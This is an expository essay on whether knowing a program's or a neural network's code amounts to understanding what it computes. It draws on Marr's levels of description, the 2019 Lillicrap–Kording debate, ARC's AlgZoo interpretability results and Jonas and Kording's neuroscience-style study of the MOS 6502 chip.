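# Whether Knowing a Program's Source Code Amounts to Understanding the System It Computes

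## What it can mean to understand a program, a brain or a trained network

Source code is the text of a program as people write and read it. Together with the input and the machine, it determines what the program will do, but philosophers of science, computer scientists and neuroscientists have all found reasons to doubt that reading every line is enough to understand the program. Programs a few lines long can surprise the people who wrote them, and engineers who wrote all the code for a machine-learning system often cannot explain why the finished system gives the answers it does. Similarly, in neuroscience, a full account of a brain's physics or wiring could still leave unexplained how the animal recognises a face. The question became more specific in 2019, when researchers debated in an exchange of papers whether anyone can understand a deep neural network (a layered system of simple computing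 units that learns from data) from the code behind it.

Much of the disagreement comes from the words "code" and "understand", which people use for quite different things.

### Code, weights and the trained network

A payroll program's source code contains the rules for working out a salary. A programmer who wants to know why the program withheld a certain amount of tax can find the lines responsible and change them. With a neural network, "the code" may mean the training code, the code that runs the finished network, or the network's weights. The first two are source code. The training code fixes the network's architecture (how many units it has and which feed into which), the objective on which it should score well, and the learning rule that adjusts it. The code that runs the finished network takes an input, does a long series of multiplications and additions, and returns an output. This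 code is often short and general, and the same text can run a network that detects tumours and one that identifies birds if the two share an architecture. Those networks differ in their weights, the numbers that training sets and that determine what a network computes. People want to understand the behaviour of the trained network, which consists of the architecture and the final weights.

A single unit is enough to show where weights come from. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, gives the standard formula: a unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a further function. A common choice for that function turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones alone, so that with two inputs

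output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂).

Suppose the inputs are 2 and 3 and the weights start at 0.5 and −0.2. The weighted sum is 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4, and the unit outputs 0.4. If the right answer in the training data is 1, the output is 0.6 too low. A typical learning rule moves each weight in the direction that reduces the error, by an amount proportional to the error and to the weight's input. With a step size of 0.05, the first weight rises by 0.05 × 0.6 × 2 = 0.06, to 0.56. The second rises by 0.05 × 0.6 × 3 = 0.09, to −0.11. The same inputs now produce 1.12 − 0.33 = 0.79, and one more step brings the output to about 0.93. Training repeats this over many examples. In a network with several layers, a procedure called backpropagation calculates how much each weight in the earlier layers contributed to the final error.

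The number 0.56 appears nowhere in the training code. Training produced it from a starting value, an example and a step size. Other weights would have worked as well, since 0.5 and 0 give exactly 1 on these inputs, and so do 2 and −1. Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes the algorithm that guides the learning from the algorithm that the network ends up with. A person may know the learning algorithm thoroughly, including mathematical guarantees about its performance, and know very little about the algorithm the network learned.

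Opening the file of weights doesn't help much either. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, points out that a deep network is in one sense fully transparent, because anyone with access can inspect every weight. But we usually lack an interpretation of the weights. Duede contrasts this with linear regression, which fits a weighted sum to data. If a regression predicts house prices from floor area and age, each coefficient has a plain meaning (so much per square metre, so much off per year), and a reader can understand the whole logic of the model from the formula. The weights of a deep network enter into the same kind of arithmetic, but in general nobody can say what a given weight stands for or how it contributes to the result.

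### Levels of description

A level of description is a way of describing a system in one vocabulary, such as that of transistors, instructions, algorithms or goals. The best-known scheme of levels comes from the vision scientist David Marr, who argued in his book *Vision* (1982) that people can hardly ever understand a complex system by extrapolating from its smallest parts. His first example was a bottle of gas. Physicists describe its temperature and pressure, and how they are related, without writing an equation for each particle, but they must still argue that this description is consistent with a description of the particles.

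Marr proposed three levels for understanding systems that process information, and illustrated them with a cash register. The top level explains what the device computes and why. A pocket calculator, for example, maps 27 and 15 to 42, which is addition, and the theory of addition holds however the numbers are written. Marr argued that a shop needs addition rather than another operation because buying nothing should cost nothing, the bill should not change if the goods are reordered or split into two piles, and a refund should cancel a purchase. Together, these conditions define addition.

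The middle level, the algorithmic level, covers how the device does this, including how it represents the numbers and what steps it performs on them. To add 27 and 15, a calculator that works in decimal adds 7 and 5, writes 2, carries 1, and goes on to the tens. A general-purpose computer converts the numbers into binary, adds 11011 and 01111, and converts the result, 101010, back into 42. Marr observed that pocket calculators mostly work in decimal and general-purpose computers in binary. The bottom level is the physical device, which for a calculator means circuits, though a child with a pencil can carry out the same decimal steps.

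Marr held that these levels are only loosely connected, and that some phenomena can be explained at only one or two of them. For example, many programming languages return 0.30000000000000004 for 0.1 + 0.2, while a decimal calculator returns 0.3. The theory of addition doesn't explain the error, and neither do the transistors, which are all working correctly. The explanation is at the algorithmic level. One tenth has no exact finite form in binary, so the computer starts from slightly wrong numbers.

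The number of levels depends partly on how a person chooses to describe the system. Marr listed four in an earlier working paper, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976), because he separated mechanisms such as adders and memories from the components that make them up. Any claim that nothing unexpected arises "between levels" therefore needs to specify which levels it compares.

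In this scheme, the makers of a trained network usually know the top level in outline, because they chose the task, and they have all of the network's numerical parts. They don't know the level in between, because nobody wrote it. Our understanding of the brain has the same gap, and our knowledge of its parts is far less complete. Marr thought that studying the parts alone would never close this gap, and he compared trying to understand perception by studying only neurons to trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers.

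### Three senses of emergence

When a description of the parts doesn't explain the behaviour of the whole, people often speak of emergence. In one of the word's several senses, a system's behaviour at one level is emergent if someone with a full description of a lower level did not foresee it. Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, turned this idea into a test for researchers who build lifelike systems in software. A designer specifies the local interactions of the parts in one language, and an observer who knows the design describes the global behaviour of the running system in another. If the behaviour still surprises the observer, the system counts as emergent. Emergence in this sense depends on the person observing, and it can disappear as that person learns more.

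The philosopher Mark Bedau calls a behaviour weakly emergent when it follows from lower-level rules but nobody can derive it except by running or simulating them. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, finds weak emergence in agent-based simulations, in which many simulated individuals each follow simple rules. Large-scale patterns appear only once the simulation runs, and researchers then need new terms to describe them. Humphreys also cites the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer able to follow every molecule in a glass of water. The computer would produce a mountain of tape, and a person would still have to work out where in it to find turbulence or temperature. So a perfect simulation may produce the behaviour without providing the higher-level description.

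Surprise and weak emergence can each occur without the other. A typing error can astonish a programmer even though a careful reading of the code would have exposed it. Specialists who have watched a pattern a thousand times are not surprised by it, yet there may still be no way to derive it except by simulation. Weak emergence is also hard to establish in practice, because the absence of a known shortcut does not prove that none exists. Marr complained that for many early programs in artificial intelligence, the only way to learn whether a program would handle a given case was to run it. He saw this as a failure of theory on the programmers' part, and hence as something that better theory could repair.

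Strong emergence is the much bolder claim that a whole has new causal powers that its parts and their laws do not determine, so even a perfect simulation of the parts would get the whole's behaviour wrong. The dispute over programs and networks does not depend on this claim. Both sides can accept that the instructions, input and hardware determine what a computer does, and still disagree about how much of it a person could foresee or derive.

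### How people judge understanding

Understanding often comes with a feeling, the "aha" of a thing falling into place. Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning* (2025), sets this feeling aside, following a warning by the philosopher J. D. Trout that it has accompanied many explanations which, by present standards, explain very little. What people can check is what someone is able to do. In practice they use at least five tests:

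- foresight, or predicting what the system will do before it runs;
- hindsight, or explaining what it did afterwards;
- intervention, or changing a part of the system and getting the intended effect;
- rebuilding the system, or making another one that works the same way;
- compact description, or stating how the system works in a form short enough for a person to hold in mind and pass on.

Philosophical accounts of understanding make some of these more precise. Alison Hills, whose account Beisbart summarises, lists six abilities that a person needs to understand why something is so. They must be able to follow someone else's explanation and explain it in their own words. They must also be able to infer the outcome from its cause and the cause from the outcome, and to do both in similar but not identical cases. The similar cases matter because they rule out someone who has merely memorised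 the answer.

Foresight also needs a restriction before it can count as understanding. Anyone who has a program and a computer can "predict" the program's output perfectly by running a copy first, and it would be strange to call that understanding. Henk de Regt's account, which Beisbart also draws on, suggests a restriction. It holds that a theory is intelligible to a scientist who can draw inferences from it without doing exact calculations. By that standard, a person who foresees a program's behaviour must have some way of working it out that takes less computation than running the program. This standard is demanding, and much of the disagreement about code is over whether it is reasonable to insist on it.

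One of Beisbart's examples shows how a person can pass some of these tests and fail others. In 2021, Weyn and colleagues trained deep networks to forecast the weather on a global grid. The networks received the values of four variables, such as the temperature two metres above the ground, at two earlier times, along with some information about terrain and sunlight. They then predicted the same variables for the next two time steps. An ensemble of 32 such networks did only slightly worse than a leading conventional model, although the ensemble was built with almost no knowledge of meteorology. The team could thus forecast the weather and could presumably train another network. But it could not have used the networks to explain why a thunderstorm broke out on a certain afternoon. According to Beisbart, a network can supply an explanation only if it contains one, and scientists typically do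 not know whether it does. A forecaster with a paper chart may be able to explain yesterday's storm by a cold front but predict tomorrow's rather less accurately than the networks.

A good track record is a reason to trust a system, but people can trust a system without understanding it. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, argue that astronomers can establish that a method is reliable without understanding how it works, provided that other methods independently check its results. If they are right, showing that a system works is little evidence that anyone understands how it works.

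### Opacity and three kinds of transparency

The lack of such knowledge is usually called opacity. Humphreys defines a process as opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all the elements of the process that are relevant to knowing its results. It is essentially opaque if the person, given the kind of being they are, could not know them all. A process that is opaque to one engineer today may therefore be clear to a colleague, or to the same engineer next year. Which elements count as relevant also varies, since one mathematician may need to see a step of a proof that another finds too trivial to mention. Humphreys thinks that most computer simulations are essentially opaque, because no human can examine and justify every step of the computation.

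He attributes this partly to speed. Creel objects that speed cannot be the obstacle, since even the simplest sum on a modern computer goes by too fast for anyone to follow, but a programmer can understand it immediately afterwards from the code and the logs. Length is a more plausible obstacle, because stepping through a long enough computation would take more than a lifetime. Even a completed trace shows only how one input led to one output, and a person may follow it without error and still have no idea what the program would do with a different input.

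Creel divides transparency into three kinds. One of them, functional transparency, is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which a system turns inputs into outputs. Climate models can lack it even though people wrote them, because over the years programmers add local fixes that have no principled basis but make the model run, and these may change the algorithm it follows.

Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code realises the algorithm. Creel stresses that this requires understanding how the code, as written, brings about the result, not just being able to read it. In her example from cosmology, scientists on the Dark Energy Survey computed the same model with two standard software packages, compared the results, and so found coding errors that the field had not known about.

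Run transparency is knowledge of a particular run of a program on a particular machine with particular data. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a telescope hanging from a high-altitude balloon, and studying the algorithm or the program text would not reveal that this had happened.

According to Creel, a person can have any one of these without the others. Someone may know that a library routine sorts a list by repeatedly merging shorter sorted lists without knowing how it was coded. Neural networks are harder to classify. Creel allows that with a small network, a person who has the weights can trace every unit's response to an image, and in that sense knows how the code realises the algorithm. But the person lacks functional transparency, because the trace does not show why the network classified the image correctly or how much each unit contributed. Duede applies Creel's scheme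 and concludes that deep networks lack structural transparency too, since it is unclear how the weights implement whatever rules the network has learned. Creel's definition seems to support Duede's conclusion. If structural transparency requires understanding how the parts bring about the result, a list of correct multiplications does not provide it, and someone who can recite every weight may still lack both functional and structural transparency.

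## The 2019 exchange over code, weights and emergence

In July 2019 Timothy Lillicrap, an AI researcher at DeepMind, and Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania, published *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* They argued that a network is much easier to understand through its training code than through its weights, and that neuroscientists should draw a lesson from this. Ierusalem and Senin replied that October in *What Does It Mean to Understand?* They agreed that people understand the code, but denied that this amounts to understanding the network.

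### The argument from compactness

Lillicrap and Kording's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Fewer than 100 lines of code are enough to define a network that can learn to recognise objects.
2. After training, the network has millions of weights, which contain its knowledge about many types of object.
3. Meaningful understanding has so far required a compact description.
4. The training code is compact, and nobody has a compact description of what the weights compute.
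5. The network is therefore much easier to understand through the code that makes it than through the resulting properties, such as its connections or its tuning (which inputs each unit responds to most).
6. Brains are probably similar, in that the rules by which they develop and learn may be far simpler than what those rules produce.
7. Neuroscientists would therefore benefit from focusing on learning and development.

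They present the comparison with brains as a conjecture. They also allow that humans or other intelligent beings may one day find ways to argue meaningfully about systems without a compact description.

Their example of a compact description comes from tic-tac-toe, which two players can play in 255,168 ways. Feronato (2010), a programmer, had a script play out every game and breaks this total down by length. The earliest possible win is on the fifth move, and 1,440 games end there (eight lines, times six orders of filling each line, times 30 ways for the opponent to place two marks elsewhere). Another 5,328 games end on the sixth move, 47,952 on the seventh, 72,576 on the eighth and 127,872 on the ninth.

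Nobody needs to memorise these games, because a policy of three rules is enough to avoid losing. For the player who moves first, these three will do:

- complete a line if you can;
- otherwise, block the opponent if they are about to complete one;
- otherwise, take the centre, or a corner if the centre is gone, or a side if the corners are gone too.

Once the first player marks the centre, the opponent can win only along an edge of the board. The first player then takes a corner, which closes two of the four edges, and the opponent must hold the opposite corner or lose at once. Two edges remain open, and the first player can always close one before the opponent can threaten both.

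Go has a board of 361 points and about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, and nobody knows a similarly short policy for it. The number of positions can't be the whole reason, as the game of Nim shows. In Nim, players take turns removing objects from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins. However large the heaps are, a player in a winning position can keep it by writing the heap sizes in binary and leaving an even number of 1s in every column. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5 (011, 100 and 101), this means taking two from the heap of 3. Before mathematicians found this rule, Nim players were in much the same situation as Go players are now. We lack a compact description of Go, but that doesn't prove that none exists.

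Many neuroscientists hope to describe the brain at a level between single neurons and behaviour, in a way that people can communicate and that still works for complex tasks. Lillicrap and Kording trace this hope to an analogy with gases. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, too many for anyone to communicate the state of each one, but temperature, pressure and a few other variables describe the gas briefly and let people predict and control it accurately.

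They don't expect this to carry over to brains, because a system that recognises objects has to contain detailed knowledge about them, and in a network that knowledge is in the weights. Swapping two identical molecules in a gas leaves the pressure the same, but swapping two weights in a network can change its output. For example, a unit with weights 0.56 and −0.11 outputs 0.79 when its inputs are 2 and 3, but 1.46 if the weights are swapped. The average of the weights is the same in both cases, so a description in terms of averages would not capture the change.

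Lindsay (2020), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*, suspects that more compact descriptions of trained networks have yet to be found. She cites a method for training networks to work equally well with a fraction of their weights, and a study in which researchers could predict up to 95% of a network's weights from the other 5%. This is some evidence that the weights contain less information than one would expect from their number. However, 5% of a million weights is still 50,000 numbers, so the shorter description would be no easier to read.

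Lindsay also points out that the dataset is not compact. ImageNet, a standard collection for object recognition, contains over a million images. The 100 lines of code do not determine the weights without those images, so someone trying to derive a network's ability to recognize dogs from its training code would also need the pictures of dogs. Lillicrap and Kording's compact description therefore leaves out the source of most of what the network learns. They could answer that neuroscientists can study how an animal learns without listing everything it has seen. That seems reasonable, but people would then understand how the network learns rather than what it has learned.

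### Three requirements

Ierusalem and Senin wrote their reply as four pages of numbered aphorisms, with the subtitle *A Tractatus*. Some of the aphorisms are obscure, but the main argument is clear enough. They hold that a description gives understanding of a system if it meets three requirements:

- **Completeness.** It covers the system at all possible levels of description.
- **No emergence.** It reduces emergence between those levels to zero, where emergence means that something arises unexpectedly.
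- **Power.** New facts do not contradict it. They add that nobody can evaluate a description without facts from beyond its scope, much as nobody can judge a forecast on the data that went into it.

They hold that emergence grows with the gap between levels, and that the remedy is to find a level in between. The error in 0.1 + 0.2 may illustrate this, since it stops being surprising once a person knows that the computer works in binary.

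Compactness has only a minor role in this scheme, as a tiebreaker between descriptions that do equally well on all three requirements. To show that compactness isn't what makes code understandable, Ierusalem and Senin imagine a model with 10,000 lines of code and only 1,000 weights, and say we would still understand the code better. This case is useful because the code in Lillicrap and Kording's example is both shorter and better understood than the weights, so that example can't show whether length makes the difference.

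Their own explanation is that code fully meets the requirements. People know all of its levels, and there is zero emergence between them. If programmers make a mistake, they can always describe how it affects everything else and why it is a mistake. If they make a mistake in the architecture of a deep network, they often can't. The whole argument then looks like this:

1. A description gives understanding if it covers all levels, leaves no emergence between them and survives new facts.
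2. Program code meets these requirements.
3. People therefore understand code, even when it is longer than the list of weights.
4. For a trained network, the code is only one of the possible levels of description, and much about the network remains unexpected to someone who has only the code.
5. Understanding the code of a network is therefore not understanding the network, just as describing a brain with physics is not understanding the brain.

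Ierusalem and Senin consider code more understandable than weights, but they deny that understanding the code amounts to understanding the trained network. These positions are consistent, since a person can understand a text very well and learn little from it about something else.

It also means the two papers contradict each other less than they seem to. Lillicrap and Kording claim that a network is *easier* to understand through its code than through its weights. This could be true even if the code falls far short of explaining the network, as long as the weights explain even less.

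The case of the 10,000 lines may not refute the compactness thesis either. Nobody understands 10,000 lines, or about 200 printed pages, by holding them all in mind. A programmer who understands a payroll system of that length knows that one part reads the timesheets, another works out the tax and a third prints the payslips, and can find the details when necessary. That description fits in a sentence, so Lillicrap and Kording could say that understanding requires a compact description of the program, even when the program is long. Ierusalem and Senin could accept this, because a summary of the parts is one of the levels they ask for, but then their example wouldn't show that understanding doesn't require compactness.

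### From the text to what it computes

The claim that code has zero emergence is ambiguous. A compiler translates source code into machine instructions, which circuits carry out. Engineers design each step to preserve what the program does, so in this sense nothing unexpected should arise between the levels. But a person could know how all the steps work and still fail to predict what the program will do with a given input.

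Turing (1950) reported that machines often surprised him, largely because he hadn't calculated enough to know what to expect, or had calculated in a hurry. He argued that people who think machines can never surprise us wrongly assume that as soon as a mind knows a fact, it also knows all the consequences of that fact.

Even the three simple rules for tic-tac-toe illustrate the fallacy. A player who follows them never loses when moving first, but can lose when moving second. Suppose X opens in a corner, O takes the centre, and X takes the opposite corner. O has nothing to complete or block, so the rules send O to a third corner. X takes the last corner, which blocks O's diagonal and threatens two lines at once. Few people who read the rules would notice this without playing it out. Very short programs and large software systems both challenge the zero-emergence claim much more strongly.

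Ierusalem and Senin could reasonably reply that their example of the mistake in the code is about hindsight. After O loses, anyone can explain the loss completely, because the rules make O block one line at a time and include nothing to prevent a double threat. When a network performs badly because of a poorly chosen architecture, there may be no comparable explanation. If zero emergence means that people can always explain a program's behaviour afterwards, the contrast between code and networks is much more plausible. But Ierusalem and Senin define emergence as unexpectedness, which is a matter of foresight, and on that definition their claim that code has zero emergence is false even for three rules.

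A similar ambiguity affects the weights. If understanding a line of code means knowing which operation it performs, then people understand every weight too, since each weight multiplies the output of one known unit and passes the result to another. We seem to understand lines of code better because a programmer wrote each one for a reason and can usually say what it was. Nobody chose the individual weights, which is why, as Duede noted, we can inspect all of them and still lack an interpretation. Ranking code above weights therefore seems right, but the better reason for doing so is that people know what the parts of a program are for.

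It is also misleading to treat the training code as a level of description of the trained network. A payroll program's source code and machine instructions describe the same computation in two vocabularies, whereas the training code describes a different, earlier computation that produced the weights. Someone who has read only the training code still lacks a description of the network itself, so if the network surprises them, the surprise is not quite one "between levels".

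The same point weakens the analogy with physics. Physics applies equally to a brain, a kidney and a stone, and it describes the brain as it is now. Training code is specific to one kind of network, includes the objective the network is supposed to meet, and describes how the network came about. Its closest counterpart in biology would be the rules of development and learning, the comparison Lillicrap and Kording make. Physics would correspond most closely to the multiplication and addition that every network performs.

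However, neither the equations of physics nor the training code contains the algorithmic level, and the analogy needs only this common feature to show that understanding the training code is not the same as understanding the network. That conclusion would hold even if ordinary code were full of surprises.

### Surprise and the observer

If emergence is unexpectedness, it depends on the observer, as in Ronald and colleagues' test. Anyone claiming that code has "zero emergence" would then need to say for which observer. Ierusalem and Senin don't, and they write as if the amount of emergence were a property of the code.

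Turing expected a critic to say that his surprise at a machine came from a creative act in his own mind and reflected no credit on the machine. He answered that finding anything surprising takes such an act, whether the surprise comes from a man, a book or a machine. The University of Birmingham's *What got lost in translation* finds it peculiar that he discussed surprise at all. He was answering Ada Lovelace, who had written that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine could not *originate* anything. Her remark was about the engine, whereas surprise depends partly on the person watching. Defining emergence as unexpectedness is open to the same objection.

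Two people observing the same program can also know very different amounts about it. Turing had written a small program for the Manchester computer that used 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from these answers to predict the next one. But Turing had the program, so with enough patience he could presumably have worked out any answer by hand.

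One way to avoid the difficulty is to hold the description fixed, rather than the person, and ask how much would still surprise someone who reasoned correctly from it. Ierusalem and Senin point in this direction in their 2019 reply, where they write that reducing emergence to zero would mean, for instance, being able to predict a trained network's performance on a task from some of its properties.

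*AlgZoo*, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published in January 2026, includes a very similar measure. It contains networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. To explain a network, researchers have to deduce its accuracy from its weights, without estimating it from a sample of test cases. They then measure the remaining surprise in bits, where one bit is the surprise of a yes-or-no check with two equally likely outcomes. ARC considers a network fully understood if the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting it, which is roughly how far training narrowed down the possible weights.

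The simplest network that ARC discusses has 10 weights, takes two numbers as input and makes a mistake about once in 13,000 cases. The researchers showed that the difference between its two outputs is always *ax* − *by*, where *x* and *y* are the inputs, and *a* and *b* are positive and depend on which of six regions the inputs fall in. In four of the regions, it is enough to know which of *a* and *b* is larger. In the other two, *a* and *b* have to be almost equal, and they agree to within one part in 2,048. The remaining mismatch accounts for the mistakes. The researchers counted 14 bits of surprise for checking the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for the four simple regions and about 22 for the two near-equalities, and judged that the total of about 40 bits plausibly matches the work done in training.

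They also believe that they more or less understand a network with 32 weights. They failed to understand one with 432 weights, which reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. They found that some of its 16 units track the largest number so far while leaving out one particular recent number. This helps because when the maximum is left out, the largest remaining number is the second-largest. Using this idea, they wrote a 22-unit network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But they couldn't match most of the trained network's units to units in their own version. They also couldn't deduce the trained network's accuracy as precisely as they could have estimated it by using the same amount of computation to run random examples. Hilton (2026), in the August talk *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, still described networks with dozens to hundreds of weights as potentially "remarkably challenging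 to fully interpret".

These results make the imaginary case of the 1,000 weights look realistic. A list of 432 numbers fits on a page or two, yet specialists who worked hard on it could not fully explain what it does. This shows that a short text can be very hard to understand. It does not contradict Lillicrap and Kording, who claimed only that compactness was necessary for understanding.

ARC's standard supports them on this point. The analysis of the 10-weight network went through the regions one by one, but the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. For a deep network, the same kind of analysis would involve many more bits of surprise than the weights take up, so ARC would not count it as a full understanding. The standard therefore limits how long an explanation may be, which is a form of compactness. Compactness thus helps decide whether anyone understands the network at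 all, which is a much larger role than breaking ties.

A count in bits still depends partly on the observer. The researchers choose which checks to make, and they could only roughly estimate how many bits of optimisation the training had supplied. Their test also covers only one fact about the network, its accuracy on a certain kind of input, while Ierusalem and Senin want a description that leaves nothing about the system unexpected.

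### All possible levels, and the gas

No real description seems able to cover a system at every possible level. Ierusalem and Senin call levels "something soft" and say that there is no strong rule for sorting facts into them, so it is hard to see how anyone could know that a list of levels was complete. The requirement to cover every level is a problem for code too. Most people who write Python do not know the layout of the processor's circuits or the physics of its transistors, and probably nobody knows all of these things, though somebody knows each one. The requirement about new facts has no natural end point either, because a running system keeps producing new facts while the description stays fixed.

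They answer this in a single line, saying that a description can meet the requirements to a low or a high degree. The line lists "stability", completeness and power, and "stability" seems to be another name for the requirement about emergence. In their conclusion they ask for low emergence in one place and zero in another. On the most charitable reading, they treat a description with every level and no emergence as an ideal that scientists can approach. They do say that research on a system is complete only once a description meets all the requirements.

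This answer makes the requirements usable, but it weakens the case against Lillicrap and Kording. If understanding comes in degrees, someone who knows a network's architecture, objective and learning rule understands it to some degree, and the disagreement is about how much. Ierusalem and Senin think such a person understands very little, because people who have the code still search by trial and error for what makes a network work, and cannot say in advance, for example, whether 101 layers would beat 100. They find it strange to recommend such an approach to neuroscience. Their objection is fair if the aim is to predict the results of changing the code, but it is weaker against Lillicrap and Kording's more modest claim that the rules of learning are a better place to start than the finished connections.

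The treatment of statistical physics is harder to defend. Ierusalem and Senin say statistical physics describes a gas at only one level, with low completeness, high emergence and low power. They think the resulting control is so poor that proposing a similar description for neuroscience is like suggesting that people stop studying neural networks. For the questions engineers ask about gases, however, the control is excellent. Halving the volume of ordinary air at constant temperature, for example, doubles its pressure to well within 1%. Statistical physics also connects two levels, because it derives the behaviour of the whole gas from that of its molecules. It explains pressure, for instance, by the impact of molecules on the walls of the container. This is a good example of how to meet the requirement about emergence, and Marr used a bottle of gas to make a similar point about how levels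 should fit together.

The complaint about completeness is stronger. Temperature and pressure leave out almost everything about where each molecule is and where it is going. Physicists rarely need these details, but a similarly brief description of the visual system might leave out which objects an animal can recognise and how it tells them apart, which is what neuroscientists want to know. Lillicrap and Kording would agree, since they raised the gas analogy to reject it. They doubt that a few mid-level variables could capture a system that performs complex tasks, while Ierusalem and Senin think such a description would cover too few of the facts even if it worked.

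## A microprocessor examined with the methods of neuroscience

A microprocessor is one of the few complicated devices that people understand at every level, because people designed every level. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) used this fact to test the usual methods of neuroscience. They treated a chip from an early games console as if it were the brain of an unknown animal, applied those methods to it, and compared the results with what engineers know about the chip.

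Before Jonas and Kording ran their experiment, others had suggested something similar. In 2002 the biologist Yuri Lazebnik asked whether a biologist could fix a radio. Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, imagined researchers who study a computer by measuring its voltages and heat, and by examining machines damaged with a hammer. They learn, for instance, that the monitor needs a working video card, but Brown doubts that they understand how the computer works.

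### A chip with nothing hidden

The chip was the MOS 6502, released in 1975 and used in the Apple I. An almost identical version ran the Atari games console. A team called Visual6502 had dissolved the packaging of several chips in hot acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope, and traced the connections between 3,510 transistors. It inferred another 1,018 transistors that only pull a wire up to a high voltage. The resulting simulation is accurate enough to run the original games.

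Jonas and Kording used the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as the chip's "behaviours". They simulated ten seconds of each and could record the state of every transistor throughout. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play and had no joystick, so the chip only started each game and drew its opening frames.

No neuroscientist has data this good about a brain. The chip's 3,510 transistors are all of one type and respond the same way every time, and the researchers could interfere with any of them. If a complete physical description were enough to understand how a system processes information, the description of this chip should have been enough.

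### One addition, from program to transistor

The engineer's description is quite different, and a single addition can illustrate it. Suppose a game has to add 15 points to a score of 27.

The programmer writes instructions to load 27 into a register (a small store that holds one byte, or eight binary digits), add 15, and save the result to memory. The chip's instruction set specifies what each instruction does, and the programmer can rely on it without knowing anything about the circuits.

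The chip fetches each instruction from memory, and a decoder turns it into electrical signals that switch on the parts the instruction needs. For an addition, these signals send the two numbers to the arithmetic unit and the result back to a register.

The arithmetic unit contains a row of eight one-bit adders, one for each binary column. Each adds two digits and the carry from the column to its right, then produces one digit of the sum and a new carry. In binary, 27 is 00011011 and 15 is 00001111. The rightmost adder gets 1 and 1, so it outputs 0 and carries 1. The next gets 1, 1 and the carry, so it outputs 1 and carries 1. The eight adders produce 00101010, which is 42.

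Each adder consists of logic gates. A NAND gate, for example, outputs 0 if both of its inputs are 1, and outputs 1 otherwise. Nine NAND gates are enough to build a one-bit adder. To make a NAND gate, engineers put two transistors in series between the output wire and the ground. They also add a pull-up, which keeps the wire at a high voltage, representing 1, unless both transistors are on. When both are on, current drains to the ground, the voltage drops, and the output is 0.

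This description covers every addition the chip can perform, though it mentions only a few of the transistors. A student who learns it can predict the result of 27 + 17 without running the simulation and explain why a broken adder gave the wrong answer.

### The "Donkey Kong transistor"

Neuroscientists often study what an animal can no longer do after damage to part of its brain. Jonas and Kording did the same with each transistor in turn, by forcing it permanently on and checking whether the chip still got as far as drawing a game's first frame. With 1,565 of the transistors, this made no difference. With 1,560, none of the games started. Another 200 stopped two of the games, and 186 stopped only one. (These counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

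It would be a mistake to call a transistor a "Donkey Kong transistor" because a fault in it stops only that game. If one of the NAND gate's two transistors is stuck on, the gate reverses its other input, which is wrong in only one case out of four, when the stuck transistor's input is 0 and the other input is 1. A game that never produces this combination before its first frame will start normally, while one that does may crash. All three games may use the gate for the same purpose and differ only in the numbers they send through it while starting up. Jonas and Kording therefore thought the finding was unlikely to generalise to other games.

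The 1,565 transistors that had no effect in the test may not be superfluous, because the test ended with the first frame and would have missed a fault that ruined the game's score a minute later.

Jonas and Kording thought that this kind of experiment would reveal more if the chip did only one thing, such as the same sum over and over. Researchers could easily write a program for that, but getting an animal to use only one of its brain's abilities is extremely difficult.

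### What the other methods found

The analysis of the wiring came closest to the engineer's description. Jonas and Kording's earlier paper, *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics* (2014), presented an algorithm that sorts cells into types by their position and connections. They tried it on the part of the 6502 that contains three of its registers. One type contained transistors that store information from one clock tick to the next. Two others mostly turned 1 into 0 and 0 into 1, and another controlled when the registers could exchange data with the rest of the chip. In 2014 they presented this as a success because computer architects would recognise the types, but in 2017 they called the results "superficially impressive" and thought them nowhere near an explanation of how the processor works. Both assessments seem fair, since the algorithm found real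 groups but the researchers needed the original schematics to say what each group was for.

To measure tuning, Jonas and Kording counted each time a transistor switched from off to on as a "spike", like the brief electrical pulse of a neuron, and compared its spike rate with the brightness of the pixel that the console had just drawn. A few transistors responded strongly to particular levels of brightness. Jonas and Kording knew that the five they showed had no direct role in setting the brightness, and suspected that the pattern came from differences between stages of the game. Researchers who found neurons with similar responses in a brain might well take them for brightness detectors.

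They also looked at how often 64 of the transistors switched together. Any two of them were almost uncorrelated, as if they acted independently, but the number that switched at the same moment varied in a way that independent transistors could not have produced. Researchers have found the same pattern in groups of neurons and have hoped to learn from it how neurons interact. In the chip, the pattern arises from very simple interactions and reveals almost nothing about them.

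Other methods, such as brain scans, measure the average activity of a region. Jonas and Kording averaged the switching of neighbouring transistors and found rhythms that differed between regions and resembled those in brain recordings. These rhythms were by-products of the computation and carried no messages between regions. The researchers then used Granger causality, which tests whether past activity in one region helps to predict later activity in another. It correctly indicated that the registers influence the accumulator, the register that holds running results. For Pitfall, however, it showed no influence in the opposite direction, although the accumulator does affect the other registers.

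Finally, Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six patterns that together accounted for much of it. Two matched the two phases of the chip's clock, and another matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These were real features of the chip, but the procedure relied on knowledge a neuroscientist would lack. They chose six patterns because that number gave the most interpretable results, and they identified the patterns by comparing them with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew.

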